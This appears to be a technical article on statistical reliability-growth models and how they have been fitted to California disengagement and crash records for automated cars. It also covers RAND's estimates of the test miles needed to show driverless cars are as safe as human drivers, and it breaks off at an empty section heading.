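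The Crow-AMSAA model can tolerate some failed fixes because it follows the overall trend in failures. Littlewood and Strigini considered this inadequate where lives are at stake. The harm a bad fix can do has no upper limit, and in their view the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield are more hopeful because a fault introduced by a bad fix can be discovered like any other, so its effect fades as miles accumulate after the fix. That argument requires a long run since the last change, which a company that retrains its network every few weeks never has. The Pentagon's operational test office asks software-heavy programmes to plan regression tests, which check that a new version still does what the old one did. These tests can catch a known fault if it returns, but they can't detect unknown faults.

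### Failures that come together

In a Poisson process, the number of failures in one stretch of miles is independent of the number in any other, and two failures practically never happen at the same instant. The variance of the count therefore equals its mean, so a fleet that expects 100 failures should usually record between 80 and 120.

Cars that share software and streets can violate both assumptions. A power cut that knocks out a city's traffic lights could disrupt dozens of them within minutes, and Koopman urges companies to keep enough remote assistants to handle such a surge. A badly marked detour would disrupt every car that passed until somebody dealt with it. Koopman and colleagues note more generally that some failures are neither random nor independent.

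Clustered failures mainly make the confidence intervals too narrow. If 100 failures came in 20 clusters of five, they would carry about as much information as 20 independent failures, and the true margin of error would be about √5, or 2.2, times as wide as the formula gives. A lower confidence limit that seemed to meet a requirement might fall short of it once corrected. An analyst can avoid this by counting each cluster as one event, but must first decide which failures belong together.

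### A curve with no floor

When β is below 1, the power law's failure rate falls towards zero as testing continues. The failure rate of a real machine usually has a floor, because some failures come from parts that developers have decided not to change, and most corrections reduce a fault without eliminating it. For a car, the floor includes crashes that no driving software could prevent, such as a lorry hitting it from behind at a red light.

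The handbook expresses the floor as *growth potential*, the highest MTBF that the programme could reach if testers found every fault they were willing to fix:

growth potential = initial MTBF / (1 − MS × FEF)

MS, the *management strategy*, is the fraction of the initial failure rate that comes from faults the developers would correct. FEF, the *fix effectiveness factor*, is the average fraction by which a correction reduces a fault's failure rate. In past Army programmes the FEF averaged 0.70. With an MS of 0.95, the denominator is 0.335, so the MTBF can at most triple, however long testing lasts. According to the handbook, software fixes may be more effective. But even if MS and FEF were both 0.99, the MTBF could reach only 50 times its initial value. A thousandfold improvement would require their product to reach 0.999.

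The power law has no such ceiling. If a car fails once in 100,000 miles and a tenth of those failures cannot be fixed, it can never do better than one failure in a million miles. A curve with α of 0.5, extended to 10,000 times the present mileage, would predict one in 10 million. The curve could still fit the existing data very well, because the unfixable failures are hard to detect while the rate of the others is still falling.

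### Ten ways to fail, or ten thousand

The power law allows for diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units while the accumulated running time rose nearly twelvefold. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

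Koopman argues that the returns could be far worse than that for driverless cars, because their failures may come from an enormous number of causes, each extremely rare. For example, two vehicles might both fail once per million miles. The first has 10 types of failure, each occurring once in 10 million miles. The second has 10,000 equally likely types, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. Both drive 10 million miles, and engineers then completely fix every type of failure they have seen.

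The chance that a type with rate r appears at least once in t miles is 1 − e^(−rt). For the first vehicle rt is 1, so each type has a 63% chance of appearing, and the fixes remove about 63% of the failure rate on average. For the second vehicle rt is 0.001, and the fixes remove about 0.1%. The first now fails once in 2.7 million miles, and the second still fails once in a million. More driving widens the gap:

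| Test miles before the fixes | Failure rate removed, 10 types | Failure rate removed, 10,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 10 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | over 99.9% | 1% |
| 10 billion | practically all | 63% |

Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) compares two hypothetical cars that each meet one "surprise" per million miles. After a billion test miles, a car with 100 possible kinds of surprise would have met each kind about ten times. A car with 100,000 kinds would have met only 1% of them, and fixing those would reduce its rate to one surprise per 1.01 million miles. The paper concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never reach acceptable safety, so cars would also need to recognise when they are facing something new.

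A curve fitted to the second vehicle alone would not mislead. Its failure rate hardly changes, so β̂ would be near 1, indicating no growth. Extrapolation can mislead when a vehicle has both kinds of fault. Suppose one car has the 10 common types and the 10,000 rare ones, so that it starts with two failures per million miles, and each type is fixed as it appears. By 50 million miles the common types are almost gone and the rate is about 1.0 per million. A power law fitted to the expected failures has a β of 0.83 and also gives 1.0 at that point, so the demonstrated failure rate is right. Extended to 500 million miles, the curve predicts 0.68 per million, but the true rate would be 0.95 because nearly all the rare types would remain.

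The second vehicle is realistic if Koopman is right that ordinary things combine in so many ways that the number of rare situations is, for practical purposes, infinite. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign is a pedestrian who may be about to cross, but a person holding a stop sign on a loose pole is probably a road worker, and the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes the same problem geometrically, as a space with many dimensions and exponentially many corners, where patching one corner does not fix the others.

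However, equally likely types are the least favourable case for the developer, as Bishop and Bloomfield show. A fault with rate r survives t miles undiscovered with probability e^(−rt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is then r e^(−rt). This is largest when r equals 1/t, which gives 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. A program that starts with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et), and it reaches this limit only if every fault has rate 1/t. The vehicle with 10 types does so at 10 million miles, with 0.37 failures per million. If the faults' rates are instead spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over five orders of magnitude, the bound is about four times too pessimistic. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, cites research suggesting that real fault rates follow a log-normal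 distribution, which also gives a less pessimistic limit.

None of this helps if a car has very many types of fault. With 10,000 types, the bound at 10 million miles is 368 failures per million miles, although the vehicle's actual rate is one. Bishop and Bloomfield acknowledge that an infinite number of infinitely small faults would produce no reliability growth at all.

A better reply is that a neural network's failure types may not be separate. Training a car on a few hundred hand-held stop signs could teach it to handle thousands of variations that were not in its training data, so one fix would remove many rare failure types at once. The school bus episode suggests that this does not happen reliably. How closely a particular car resembles the first vehicle or the second depends on the balance between the two effects, and a plain count of failures provides little evidence about that balance.

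### Projection models

A log that identifies each failure's type contains more information. Suppose both vehicles drive their 10 million miles before anyone fixes anything. Each will have about 10 failures, but the first vehicle's will come from about six types, with several types repeating, while the second's will almost certainly all be of different types. Frequent repeats mean that testing has found most of the failure types.

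*Projection models* use this information to estimate the reliability of a system after its next batch of fixes. One of them, Crow Extended, divides failure types into those that engineers will leave alone, those they fix during the test and those whose fixes wait until the end. The Department of Defense handbook works through a 400-hour test with 56 failures. Ten came from types that engineers would not fix, 14 from types they fixed along the way, and 32 from 16 types with delayed fixes. The calculation goes as follows:

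1. Fit the ordinary Crow-AMSAA curve to all 56 failures. It gives a current rate of 0.1298 per hour, or an MTBF of 7.7 hours.
2. Subtract 0.0800, the rate of the 32 failures whose fixes are still to come.
3. Add back 0.0196 for what the fixes will leave behind. Engineers judged that each would remove between 46% and 92% of its fault's failure rate.
4. Add 0.0230 for types that have not appeared yet, which nobody can have fixed. This is the rate at which new types were still turning up at the end of the test, 0.0319 per hour, multiplied by the average fix effectiveness of 0.72.

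The result is 0.0924 failures per hour, an MTBF of 10.8 hours. The model can therefore represent the jump, which the ordinary curve cannot. Step 4 also addresses part of Koopman's argument. For the vehicle with 10,000 types, new types would still be appearing about once per million miles, and the fixes would lower the projected failure rate by almost nothing. According to the National Academies panel, projections that ignore unseen types are too optimistic.

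The Pentagon's operational test office recommends Crow Extended as one of two models for planning growth in software-intensive systems, but some of its assumptions fit driverless cars poorly. The model assumes that fixes introduce no new failure types, which is doubtful for a retrained network. The figures for how effective fixes are often come from engineers' opinions. Someone must also decide whether missing a cyclist at dusk and missing one in rain are the same failure type, and that choice can change the estimate substantially.

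Crow Extended doesn't fully solve the problem of the missing floor either, because step 1 uses a power law that falls towards zero. The handbook acknowledges that this contradicts the assumption that some failure types occur at a constant rate, and warns of problems if those types' combined rate exceeds the curve's current estimate. In the example, their combined rate is 0.105 failures per hour and the curve's estimate is 0.130, so the inconsistency has little effect. An analyst could instead add a constant to the curve, ρ(t) = c + λβt^(β−1), and estimate the floor c from the data. But c is hard to estimate until the curve has begun to flatten, which hasn't yet happened in a programme that is still improving fast.

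The National Academies panel considered it reasonable to plan a test programme with a growth model if the planners chose a plausible growth rate, preferably one based on similar systems. It also considered the models appropriate for tracking current reliability, subject to checks on their assumptions, though it suspected that in many cases they were only curve fitting and no better than ordinary regression. It did not support using them for forecasting unless someone had comprehensively validated them, and it expected such a validation to show regularly that they could not predict reliability "past the very near future".

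## Growth curves fitted to disengagement records

Companies that test automated cars in California must report their disengagements to the state, which provides public data for checking the National Academies panel's doubts about growth models. Several research teams have fitted growth curves to those reports, some with the power law and others with rival models.

### The California records

Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles has allowed companies with a permit to test automated cars on public roads with a driver at the wheel. They must report every collision within ten days and file a yearly list of disengagements, along with the miles each car drove autonomously each month. By July 2020, 62 companies held permits. Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, noted that Arizona, where Waymo was moving much of its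 testing, did not require companies to disclose disengagements or accidents.

The reports don't give the fleet's total mileage at each disengagement, which the usual Crow-AMSAA formulas require. Until December 2017 they gave only the number of disengagements in each month. Since then they have given the date of each one.

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles*, examined the first 26 months of disengagement records, from September 2014 to November 2016. Twelve companies drove 144 cars a total of 1,116,605 miles and reported 5,328 disengagements and 42 crashes. At the US traffic death rate, that distance would produce about 0.01 deaths, far too few to fit a growth curve to.

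Crashes are frequent enough to count, but Merkel, a software engineer at Monash University in Australia, explained that they are a poor guide to progress. Safety drivers prevent some of the crashes that the software would have caused, and other road users cause many of the rest. Earlier research had found that accidents in the Californian tests rose in proportion to mileage, but the software could still have been improving. Disengagements are far more numerous and depend more directly on the software.

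### Whether a disengagement marks a dangerous failure

Disengagements vary widely in seriousness. In 2016 Nissan reported one caused by a frozen software module and another caused by the car's failure to see the vehicle ahead, and each adds one to the total. Banerjee and colleagues found that the car initiated about half of Waymo's disengagements and the driver the rest. Many of the drivers' takeovers are precautions, and the car might have coped alone.

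Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, call unnecessary takeovers false positives. A driver may take over because they doubt that the car can handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern, or because they find the ride uncomfortable. Disengagement records also omit false negatives, which are dangerous situations that neither the car nor the driver recognises and that end harmlessly by luck.

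If the proportion of such errors stayed the same, they would do little harm to a growth curve, because halving the number of dangerous situations would still halve the number of disengagements. Zhao and colleagues expect the proportion to change, since drivers trust a better car more and may watch it less closely. Suppose a fleet meets 100 dangerous situations in a million miles and its drivers catch 90 of them. A year later it meets only 50 over the same distance, but the drivers have relaxed and catch 35. Disengagements have fallen by 61% and dangerous situations by 50%, but the number of dangerous situations that nobody caught has risen from 10 to 15.

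There is some evidence that drivers do relax. Banerjee and colleagues found that test drivers' reaction times lengthened as miles accumulated, with a correlation of 0.19 at Waymo and 0.11 at Mercedes-Benz. Both correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are weak, with mileage accounting for only about 4% and 1% of the variation.

Companies also differ in what they report. Volkswagen listed only disengagements that the car initiated, while Bosch and Cruise, General Motors' driverless car company, described all of theirs as planned tests. Waymo had one crash for every 18 disengagements and Cruise one for every 20, but Nissan had one for every 135 and Delphi one for every 572. Nissan and Delphi had only one crash each, so their figures are very uncertain. Still, a gap this wide suggests that disengagements at different companies do not represent the same amount of danger.

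Merkel thought it at least plausible that the disengagement rate follows the rate at which the car would have crashed without a backup driver. Merkel argued that a company could hardly launch a driverless service if its cars often needed rescuing, but warned regulators against setting a threshold for the disengagement rate, because manufacturers might then tell their drivers not to intervene in marginal situations. Zhao and colleagues accepted that many disengagements are near misses from which engineers can learn, but called it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat the rate as an indicator of safety.

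There is little direct evidence linking disengagements to collisions. In JMP's *Exploring Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 talk about the company's statistics software, a Virginia Tech researcher plotted Waymo's monthly collisions per mile against its monthly disengagements per mile. Months with higher disengagement rates tended to have higher collision rates. The relationship was statistically significant but modest, with a lot of scatter, and dividing both counts by the same mileage may have produced part of it. Caleb King, a developer at JMP, had reported in an earlier talk that Waymo's monthly disengagements varied little with the miles driven. If the same is true of collisions, both rates would be high in months with little driving, and they would be correlated even if the two kinds of event were unrelated.

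Even with a perfect count of dangerous failures, the trend could still mislead, because any single update can make the car worse. Zhao and colleagues point out that the estimate that matters for safety is the one made just after the latest change, when the new version has hardly any record. Suppose an update doubles the disengagement rate of a fleet that had been disengaging once every 10,000 miles. The fleet would still have a 37% chance of covering the next 5,000 miles without a disengagement, and the curve would keep showing improvement until one occurred.

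### Power laws and their rivals

Banerjee and colleagues plotted disengagements against miles on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line for each company. These are Duane plots, so each line is a power law, but the team fitted them by ordinary regression rather than Crow's statistical method. Across all the companies, disengagements per mile fell steeply as miles accumulated, with a correlation of −0.87 between the logarithms. Some of this trend reflects differences between companies rather than improvement within them, since Waymo drove more than 90% of the miles and had by far the lowest rate.

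Waymo's own record is better evidence of growth. Waymo reported 341 disengagements in its first 424,332 miles and 123 in the next 635,868. A Duane line through the two running totals has a β of 0.34, or a growth rate α of 0.66, slightly above the 0.3 to 0.6 that NIST considers typical. The fitted MTBF after 1.06 million miles is about 6,800 miles, compared with an average of 2,300 over the whole period. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the fit does not test the model.

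Merkel turned to *software reliability growth models*, a family of models of how a program's failure rate changes as programmers remove its faults. The Musa-Okumoto model assumes that each failure, once corrected, lowers the failure rate by a fixed proportion. If ρ₀ is the rate at the start and N the number of failures so far, the rate is

ρ = ρ₀ e^(−θN)

where θ is a constant to estimate. With θ of 0.01, each failure cuts the rate by about 1%, and after 100 failures the rate is 37% of its starting value. The Gompertz model instead gives an S-shaped curve. Testers find few failures at first, then many as they learn where to look, and then few again as the faults run out. The table sets these beside the power law and two other models that researchers have applied to the Californian data.

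| Model | Expected failures by t | Behaviour in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Power law (Duane, Crow-AMSAA) | λt^β | Failures never stop; ten times the testing multiplies the rate by 10^(−α) |
| Musa-Okumoto | (1/θ) ln(1 + ρ₀θt) | Failures never stop; ten times the testing cuts the rate to about a tenth |
| Goel-Okumoto | a(1 − e^(−bt)) | Total failures never exceed a |
| Gompertz | a·k^(b^t), with b and k below 1 | Total failures never exceed a |
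| Weibull with a ceiling | a(1 − e^(−bt^c)) | Total failures never exceed a |

The Weibull model in the last row is different from the Weibull process, which is another name for Crow-AMSAA. The two are nearly the same early in testing, while bt^c is small, but only the Weibull model has a ceiling on total failures, which it approaches as testing continues.

These differences matter most in extrapolation. Suppose a power law with α of 0.5 and a Musa-Okumoto curve give the same failure rate for a car late in testing. After a hundred times as many miles, the power law predicts 10% of that rate and the Musa-Okumoto curve about 1%.

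Merkel used the records of the two companies that had driven furthest in California by the end of 2017, Waymo with over 1.4 million miles and Cruise with about 141,000. The Musa-Okumoto curve fitted the cumulative monthly totals with a standard error of 2.50 disengagements for Waymo and 2.47 for Cruise, compared with 5.70 and 7.55 for the Gompertz curve. Merkel saw no sign of an S shape in the data and thought this reasonable, since drivers on ordinary roads don't have to learn how to find faults.

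The fits are probably less precise than these figures suggest. Each cumulative total contains all the earlier ones, so a chance excess of disengagements in one month carries over into every later point, and a smooth curve through such totals nearly always appears to fit well. Merkel used least squares, which treats the points as independent, because the published likelihood formulas for Musa-Okumoto require the distance between individual disengagements. Monthly totals would have been enough for a likelihood fit of any curve, as totals were for the handbook's aircraft inspections.

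### Forecasting the next disengagement

A model that describes past disengagements well may still forecast badly. Merkel tested this by fitting the curves to the first two thirds of the months and comparing them with the rest. The fitting software produced no plausible Gompertz solution for either company. The Musa-Okumoto curves broadly matched the later data, but they predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise, and their confidence intervals were wide. Waymo's disengagements were easier to forecast because the company cut its Californian mileage towards the end of the period, while Cruise was increasing its mileage there.

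Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, ran a more demanding test on 51 months of Waymo data containing 528 disengagements. They used a toolset with eight growth models and reported results for five, including Duane's power law, Musa-Okumoto and Goel-Okumoto. They trusted no model in advance, so after each disengagement they used every model to forecast the distance to the next one, then compared the forecast with the actual distance.

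A forecast of this kind is a probability distribution, so a single result cannot prove it right or wrong, and the analyst has to check many forecasts together. If a model gave a 30% chance that the next disengagement would come within 2,000 miles, and it came at exactly 2,000, the analyst records 0.30. For a sound model, a tenth of the recorded values should be below 0.1 and half below 0.5. If half are below 0.2, disengagements are coming sooner than the model predicts, so the model is too optimistic. The analyst can then *recalibrate* it by correcting each new forecast for the bias in the earlier ones.

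Most of the models were biased. Goel-Okumoto was too optimistic and two others were too pessimistic, while Musa-Okumoto needed the least correction. Recalibration removed most of the bias. After about the 400th disengagement, four of the five recalibrated models, including the power law, forecast about equally well and better than Goel-Okumoto. Their forecasts of the median distance to the next disengagement were 7,000 to 8,000 miles. If disengagements come at a constant rate between updates, that corresponds to an MTBF of roughly 10,000 to 11,500 miles.

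The records gave only monthly totals, so the team placed each month's disengagements at random points along that month's miles, and repeated this to see whether the results changed. The individual distances are therefore partly simulated, but the month-to-month trend comes from the records.

Zhao and colleagues recommend such forecasts for planning tests, not for deciding whether a car is safe. They checked the forecasts only against the next disengagement, a few thousand miles ahead, which is the very near future the National Academies panel had in mind. Four models that predict equally well over that distance can still give different forecasts far beyond it.

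### Whether the rate was still falling

Once companies began to give the date of each disengagement, researchers could analyse individual cars. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, studied the four companies with the most extensive testing over the 24 months from December 2017 to November 2019. They measured improvement by calendar date, not accumulated miles, and adjusted for how far each car had driven. They fitted the Musa-Okumoto, Gompertz and ceiling Weibull curves and a *spline*, a flexible curve made of short polynomial pieces, but not the Crow-AMSAA power law.

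| Company | Cars | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Best of the three standard curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,136 | 224 | 12,100 | Gompertz |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,278,661 | 154 | 8,300 | Gompertz |
| Pony AI | 23 | 190,871 | 43 | 4,400 | Weibull |
| Zoox | 32 | 97,780 | 58 | 1,700 | Musa-Okumoto |

The team ranked the curves by the *Akaike information criterion* (AIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, with lower scores better. For Waymo, the three standard curves scored 2,769.7, 2,769.8 and 2,770.6, differences too small to favour any of them. Gompertz, which had fitted worst in Merkel's study, had the lowest score of the three. The spline scored 2,756.2, a clear improvement, which implies that Waymo's rate had bends that none of the standard curves could follow. For Zoox, the best-fitting Musa-Okumoto curve had θ equal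 to zero, which means a constant rate.

Hong and colleagues concluded that reliability was improving overall. By November 2019 the estimated rate was about 0.05 disengagements per thousand miles at Waymo and Cruise and about 0.1 at Pony AI, while Zoox's rate stayed flat at 0.6. Every Pony AI disengagement in the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little, and the company's improvement looks dramatic because its curve starts at 10 per thousand miles. Waymo's estimated parameters give a rate that rose from roughly 0.08 to 0.09 over about eight months, then fell to 0.06.

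Two of the researchers' assumptions held up better. They found no sign that some cars were more prone to disengagements than others, which makes sense if the whole fleet runs the same software. For Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, all three standard curves lay inside the spline's 95% confidence band, so the curves were at least acceptable.

A new analysis of the same data has weakened the case that Waymo improved during those two years. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, totalled each company's disengagements by month and estimated the monthly percentage change in the rate per mile. They also allowed for excess scatter, because the variance of Waymo's monthly counts around the trend was about twice what a Poisson process implies. This correction multiplies the standard error by √2.03, or about 1.4.

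| Company | Change in rate per month | Standard error, allowing for scatter | Evidence of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −2.1% | 1.6 points | None beyond chance |
| Cruise | −7.0% | 1.2 points | Clear |
| Pony AI | −13.6% | 4.2 points | Clear |
| Zoox | +0.8% | 2.3 points | None |

Waymo's 95% interval runs from a fall of about 5% a month to a rise of about 1%. Pan and colleagues therefore advise a company in that position to keep monitoring rather than report progress. They add that correcting the standard error does not explain the scatter, which could come from changes in the fleet or the routes.

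Waymo may still have been improving during the two years, even though they show no clear trend. Between 2015 and 2016 its cars disengaged about once in 5,200 miles. At that rate they would have disengaged about 520 times in the later 2.7 million miles, but they did so 224 times. The Duane line through Waymo's two early totals, extended fourfold in miles, predicts about 222 disengagements over the same stretch, from 1.4 million to 4.1 million miles. Luck must have played some part in so close a match, because the uncertainty in the line's slope alone could change the prediction by about 30 disengagements either way. The line also implies that the rate should have halved during the two years. Both a halving and no change lie well inside Pan and colleagues' interval, so 224 disengagements are too few to distinguish steady power-law growth from a plateau.

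### A new fleet

The smooth decline ended in 2021. King analysed Waymo's disengagements from 2014 to 2021 by calendar month and described all the models used as nonhomogeneous Poisson processes, which are Poisson processes with a changing rate. The 2025 JMP talk, which uses the same part of the software, gives the change-point model's full name as piecewise Weibull, with the constants λ and β. In this model, one Crow-AMSAA power law gives way to another at a date the software estimates.

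The analysis found one large break in Waymo's record, but King judged by eye that there were about four phases. The fleet was down to six or seven disengagements a month by 2020, then rose to almost 30 in 2021. King matched the phases to vehicle identification numbers and found that a new series of vehicles had entered the fleet that year. The older series had a constant rate of about one disengagement per car every five months. Cars in the new series began at about one every two months and worsened to one every two or three weeks.

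King's curves use calendar time and do not account for mileage, which exaggerates the contrast. According to the 2025 JMP talk, Waymo's testing stopped for some months in 2020 because of the pandemic and then grew to a peak in 2021 and 2022. Disengagements were therefore rarer before 2021 partly because the cars were driving less. The pattern by vehicle series is harder to explain this way, since it compares cars that were running at the same time.

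In *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) used ReliaSoft's software to study Waymo's San Francisco fleet over much the same period, separating disengagements by cause. Those that Waymo attributed to a software discrepancy came almost entirely from vehicles that entered service between December 2020 and November 2021. The rate of these disengagements rose at first, then fell markedly after about six months. King had expected the rate for new vehicles to fall in this way, but King's data ended too early to show it.

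The power law fitted this pattern badly, whether the authors plotted it by days or by miles, because no value of β produces a rate that rises and then falls. They concluded that they could not use the power law to forecast. They suggested other curves that can rise and then fall, such as the inverse Weibull, but did not fit them. They also had no record of software versions, and assumed that every update reached every vehicle in the group.

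Disengagements that Waymo attributed to perception, in which a camera, radar or laser sensor failed to detect an object accurately, showed no improvement. After about 100 days the rate was nearly constant, at one per car roughly every four years. The rate rose with a car's mileage, most noticeably beyond 18,000 miles. An individual car's mileage is a poor measure of development, because a software update reaches new and old cars alike, so the rise may be weak evidence about the software. The flat rate over time is more troubling, because failing to detect an object is closer to a dangerous failure than most of the events in the reports.

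The studies support using growth curves to estimate a company's current disengagement rate and forecast it a short way ahead, provided the company keeps the same vehicles and improves them steadily. Several curves can do this, and the power law did well on Waymo's early record. No curve was best for every company, and the shape changed depending on whether researchers used fleet miles, calendar days or the mileage of each car. An estimate of α therefore describes a particular fleet over a particular period, and a planner cannot assume that it will hold for the next vehicle. A curve fitted up to 2020 could not have predicted the jump in 2021. The studies also do not establish how many serious crashes a given disengagement rate implies, or whether that number stays the same as the cars improve.

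### A safety test without a growth curve

To assess whether Waymo's cars were as safe as human drivers, Jäger and colleagues counted crashes of cars with no one at the wheel and assumed a constant crash rate, rather than fitting a growth curve to disengagements.

Their human benchmark came from a University of Michigan study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018, on roads with speed limits of up to 35 miles an hour. In 5.6 million miles those drivers had 66 crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, or one every 85,027 miles. Since one party is usually to blame for a collision between two vehicles, the authors assumed that the ride-hail drivers had caused half of these crashes. That gives a benchmark of one such crash caused mainly by the ride-hail driver every 170,054 miles.

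Waymo's driverless cars had 21 recorded crashes between March 2022 and February 2024. In most of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo while it was stopped in traffic. Reviewers judged from the crash reports that the Waymo was at fault in five, two with a meaningful risk of injury and three minor. The reports often lacked basic facts such as speed. One collision was with cardboard debris, and the reviewers said they did not know whether the car would have reacted correctly to an animal or a person.

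Waymo's fleet had driven 1,240,569 miles. At the human rate, it would have caused 7.3 crashes with a risk of injury, and the chance of two or fewer would have been 2.4%. Waymo caused two, so the confidence that its rate was no worse than the benchmark was 97.6%. If only one of those crashes carried a risk of injury, the confidence rises to 99.4%. For crashes of any severity, a human driver would have caused about 40 and Waymo caused five, so the confidence is above 99.9999%. Even if 14 disengagements of the driverless cars had each ended in a minor crash, it would be over 99.98%.

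The result for minor crashes is therefore solid, but the result for injuries depends on a few judgements. If one more of the five crashes had been classed as serious, the confidence would have dropped to 93%, below the usual 95%. If the ride-hail drivers had caused only a third of their crashes, the benchmark would be stricter, at one crash in 255,000 miles, and the confidence with two serious crashes would be 86%. The test also assumes that the car did not change over the two years of driving, although companies update their software often.

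The same test was not possible for deaths, because the paper had no figure for fatal crashes among the ride-hail drivers. The national rate would not have helped, because at that rate human drivers would cause about 0.014 deaths in 1.24 million miles, and a far more dangerous fleet could easily have covered that distance without killing anyone.

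## The miles needed to prove a fixed design as safe as human drivers

The San Francisco fleet's 1.24 million driverless miles were far too few to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. A developer can calculate how many miles would be enough if it freezes the design, because the death rate then stays constant and the constant-rate Poisson process applies without a growth curve.

### A test with no deaths

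A fleet that kills people at a constant rate of r per mile has a chance of e^(−rn) of driving n miles without a death. The test sets r to the human rate and makes n so large that a fleet this dangerous would rarely get through. For confidence C, the chance of a lucky clean run can be at most 1 − C:

e^(−rn) ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the distance:

n ≥ −ln(1 − C) / r

To show this at 95% confidence, the fleet must drive about three times the average distance between deaths in ordinary traffic without a death, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. At RAND's 2013 benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles.

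The 95% confidence level means that a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would pass the test only 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a fleet that passes is safer than human drivers, which also depends on what engineers knew about the fleet before the test.

The test also fails many fleets that are safer than human drivers. A fleet with half the human death rate would expect 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of recording none. A fleet with a tenth of the human death rate would still fail about one time in four.

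### Allowing for deaths

A developer can make the test fairer by allowing some deaths and driving further. If the test allows k deaths, the chance that a fleet at the human rate has k or fewer must be at most 1 − C:

e^(−rn) × [1 + rn + (rn)²/2! + … + (rn)^k/k!] ≤ 1 − C

There is no direct formula for n when k is above zero, so a computer finds it by trial. For one death at 95% confidence, rn has to reach 4.74, which takes 435 million miles. For two deaths, rn has to reach 6.30, which takes 578 million miles.

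| Deaths allowed | Miles needed | Expected deaths at the human rate | Chance that a fleet twice as safe passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 3.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 435 million | 4.7 | 31% |
| 2 | 578 million | 6.3 | 39% |
| 5 | 964 million | 10.5 | 57% |
| 12 | 1.78 billion | 19.4 | 82% |

The developer has to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose it plans to drive 275 million miles without a death, has one, and continues to 435 million miles to try to pass on the second row. A fleet as dangerous as human traffic would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time. Allowing a further extension to 578 million miles after a second death raises the chance to 9.4%, nearly twice the intended 5%.

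### RAND's three questions

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive for three purposes:

1. to show, without a single failure, that their failure rate is no higher than the human rate;
2. to estimate their failure rate to within 20%;
3. to show that they are better than human drivers, if they really are 20% better.

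To turn miles into years, they imagined 100 cars, a larger test fleet than any they knew of, driving around the clock all year at an average of 25 miles an hour. Such a fleet covers 21.9 million miles a year. These are their answers at 95% confidence:

| Purpose | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
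| Estimate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The second row follows from the margin of error on a count. With x deaths, the 95% margin is about 1.96/√x times the estimate. A 20% margin therefore requires x = 96, and a fleet with the human death rate would have 96 deaths in 8.8 billion miles.

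For the third row, let s be the fleet's true death rate. The formula is

n = s × [(1.645 + z) / (r − s)]²

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and z depends on the test's *power*, the chance that a fleet which really is better will pass. With z at 0 the power is 50%, and a fleet 20% better than human drivers needs 5 billion miles, or about 225 years. With z at 0.842 the power is 80%, and the distance is 11 billion miles, or 518 years before rounding. Both figures are in the report, which is why accounts of it differ. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, compare their own method with the 5 billion. A fleet only 5% better than human drivers would need 215 billion miles at 80% power, which would take nearly 10,000 years.

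The formula is an approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend when testers expect more than 30 failures. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers meets that condition, with about 43 expected deaths in 5 billion miles. For a fleet twice as safe as human drivers, the formula gives 1.1 billion miles, but only six deaths would be expected in that distance, which is too few for the approximation. The exact calculation, in the last row of the earlier table, gives 1.8 billion miles.

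Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. They recommended adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, along with regulations that change as evidence arrives, and warned that some uncertainty would remain even then. They did not conclude that driverless cars are dangerous, or that regulators should keep them off the road until a fleet has driven the required miles. They acknowledged that fewer miles might be enough to answer a different question, such as whether the cars are at most slightly worse than human drivers.

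RAND's 400-year figure is easy to criticize because it assumes a fleet of 100 cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on the System Safety mailing list for engineers, Jones (2025) called the figure "just silly" and calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), who wrote the 1993 paper on ultra-high dependability with Littlewood, replied that RAND was asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. A regulator can look back at an airliner's record after years of service, but at certification it is hard to tell whether a new type will be one of the rare bad ones.

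That answers Jones on permission to launch. It is a weaker answer once a regulator has let a fleet grow, and Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026.

### Objections to the premises

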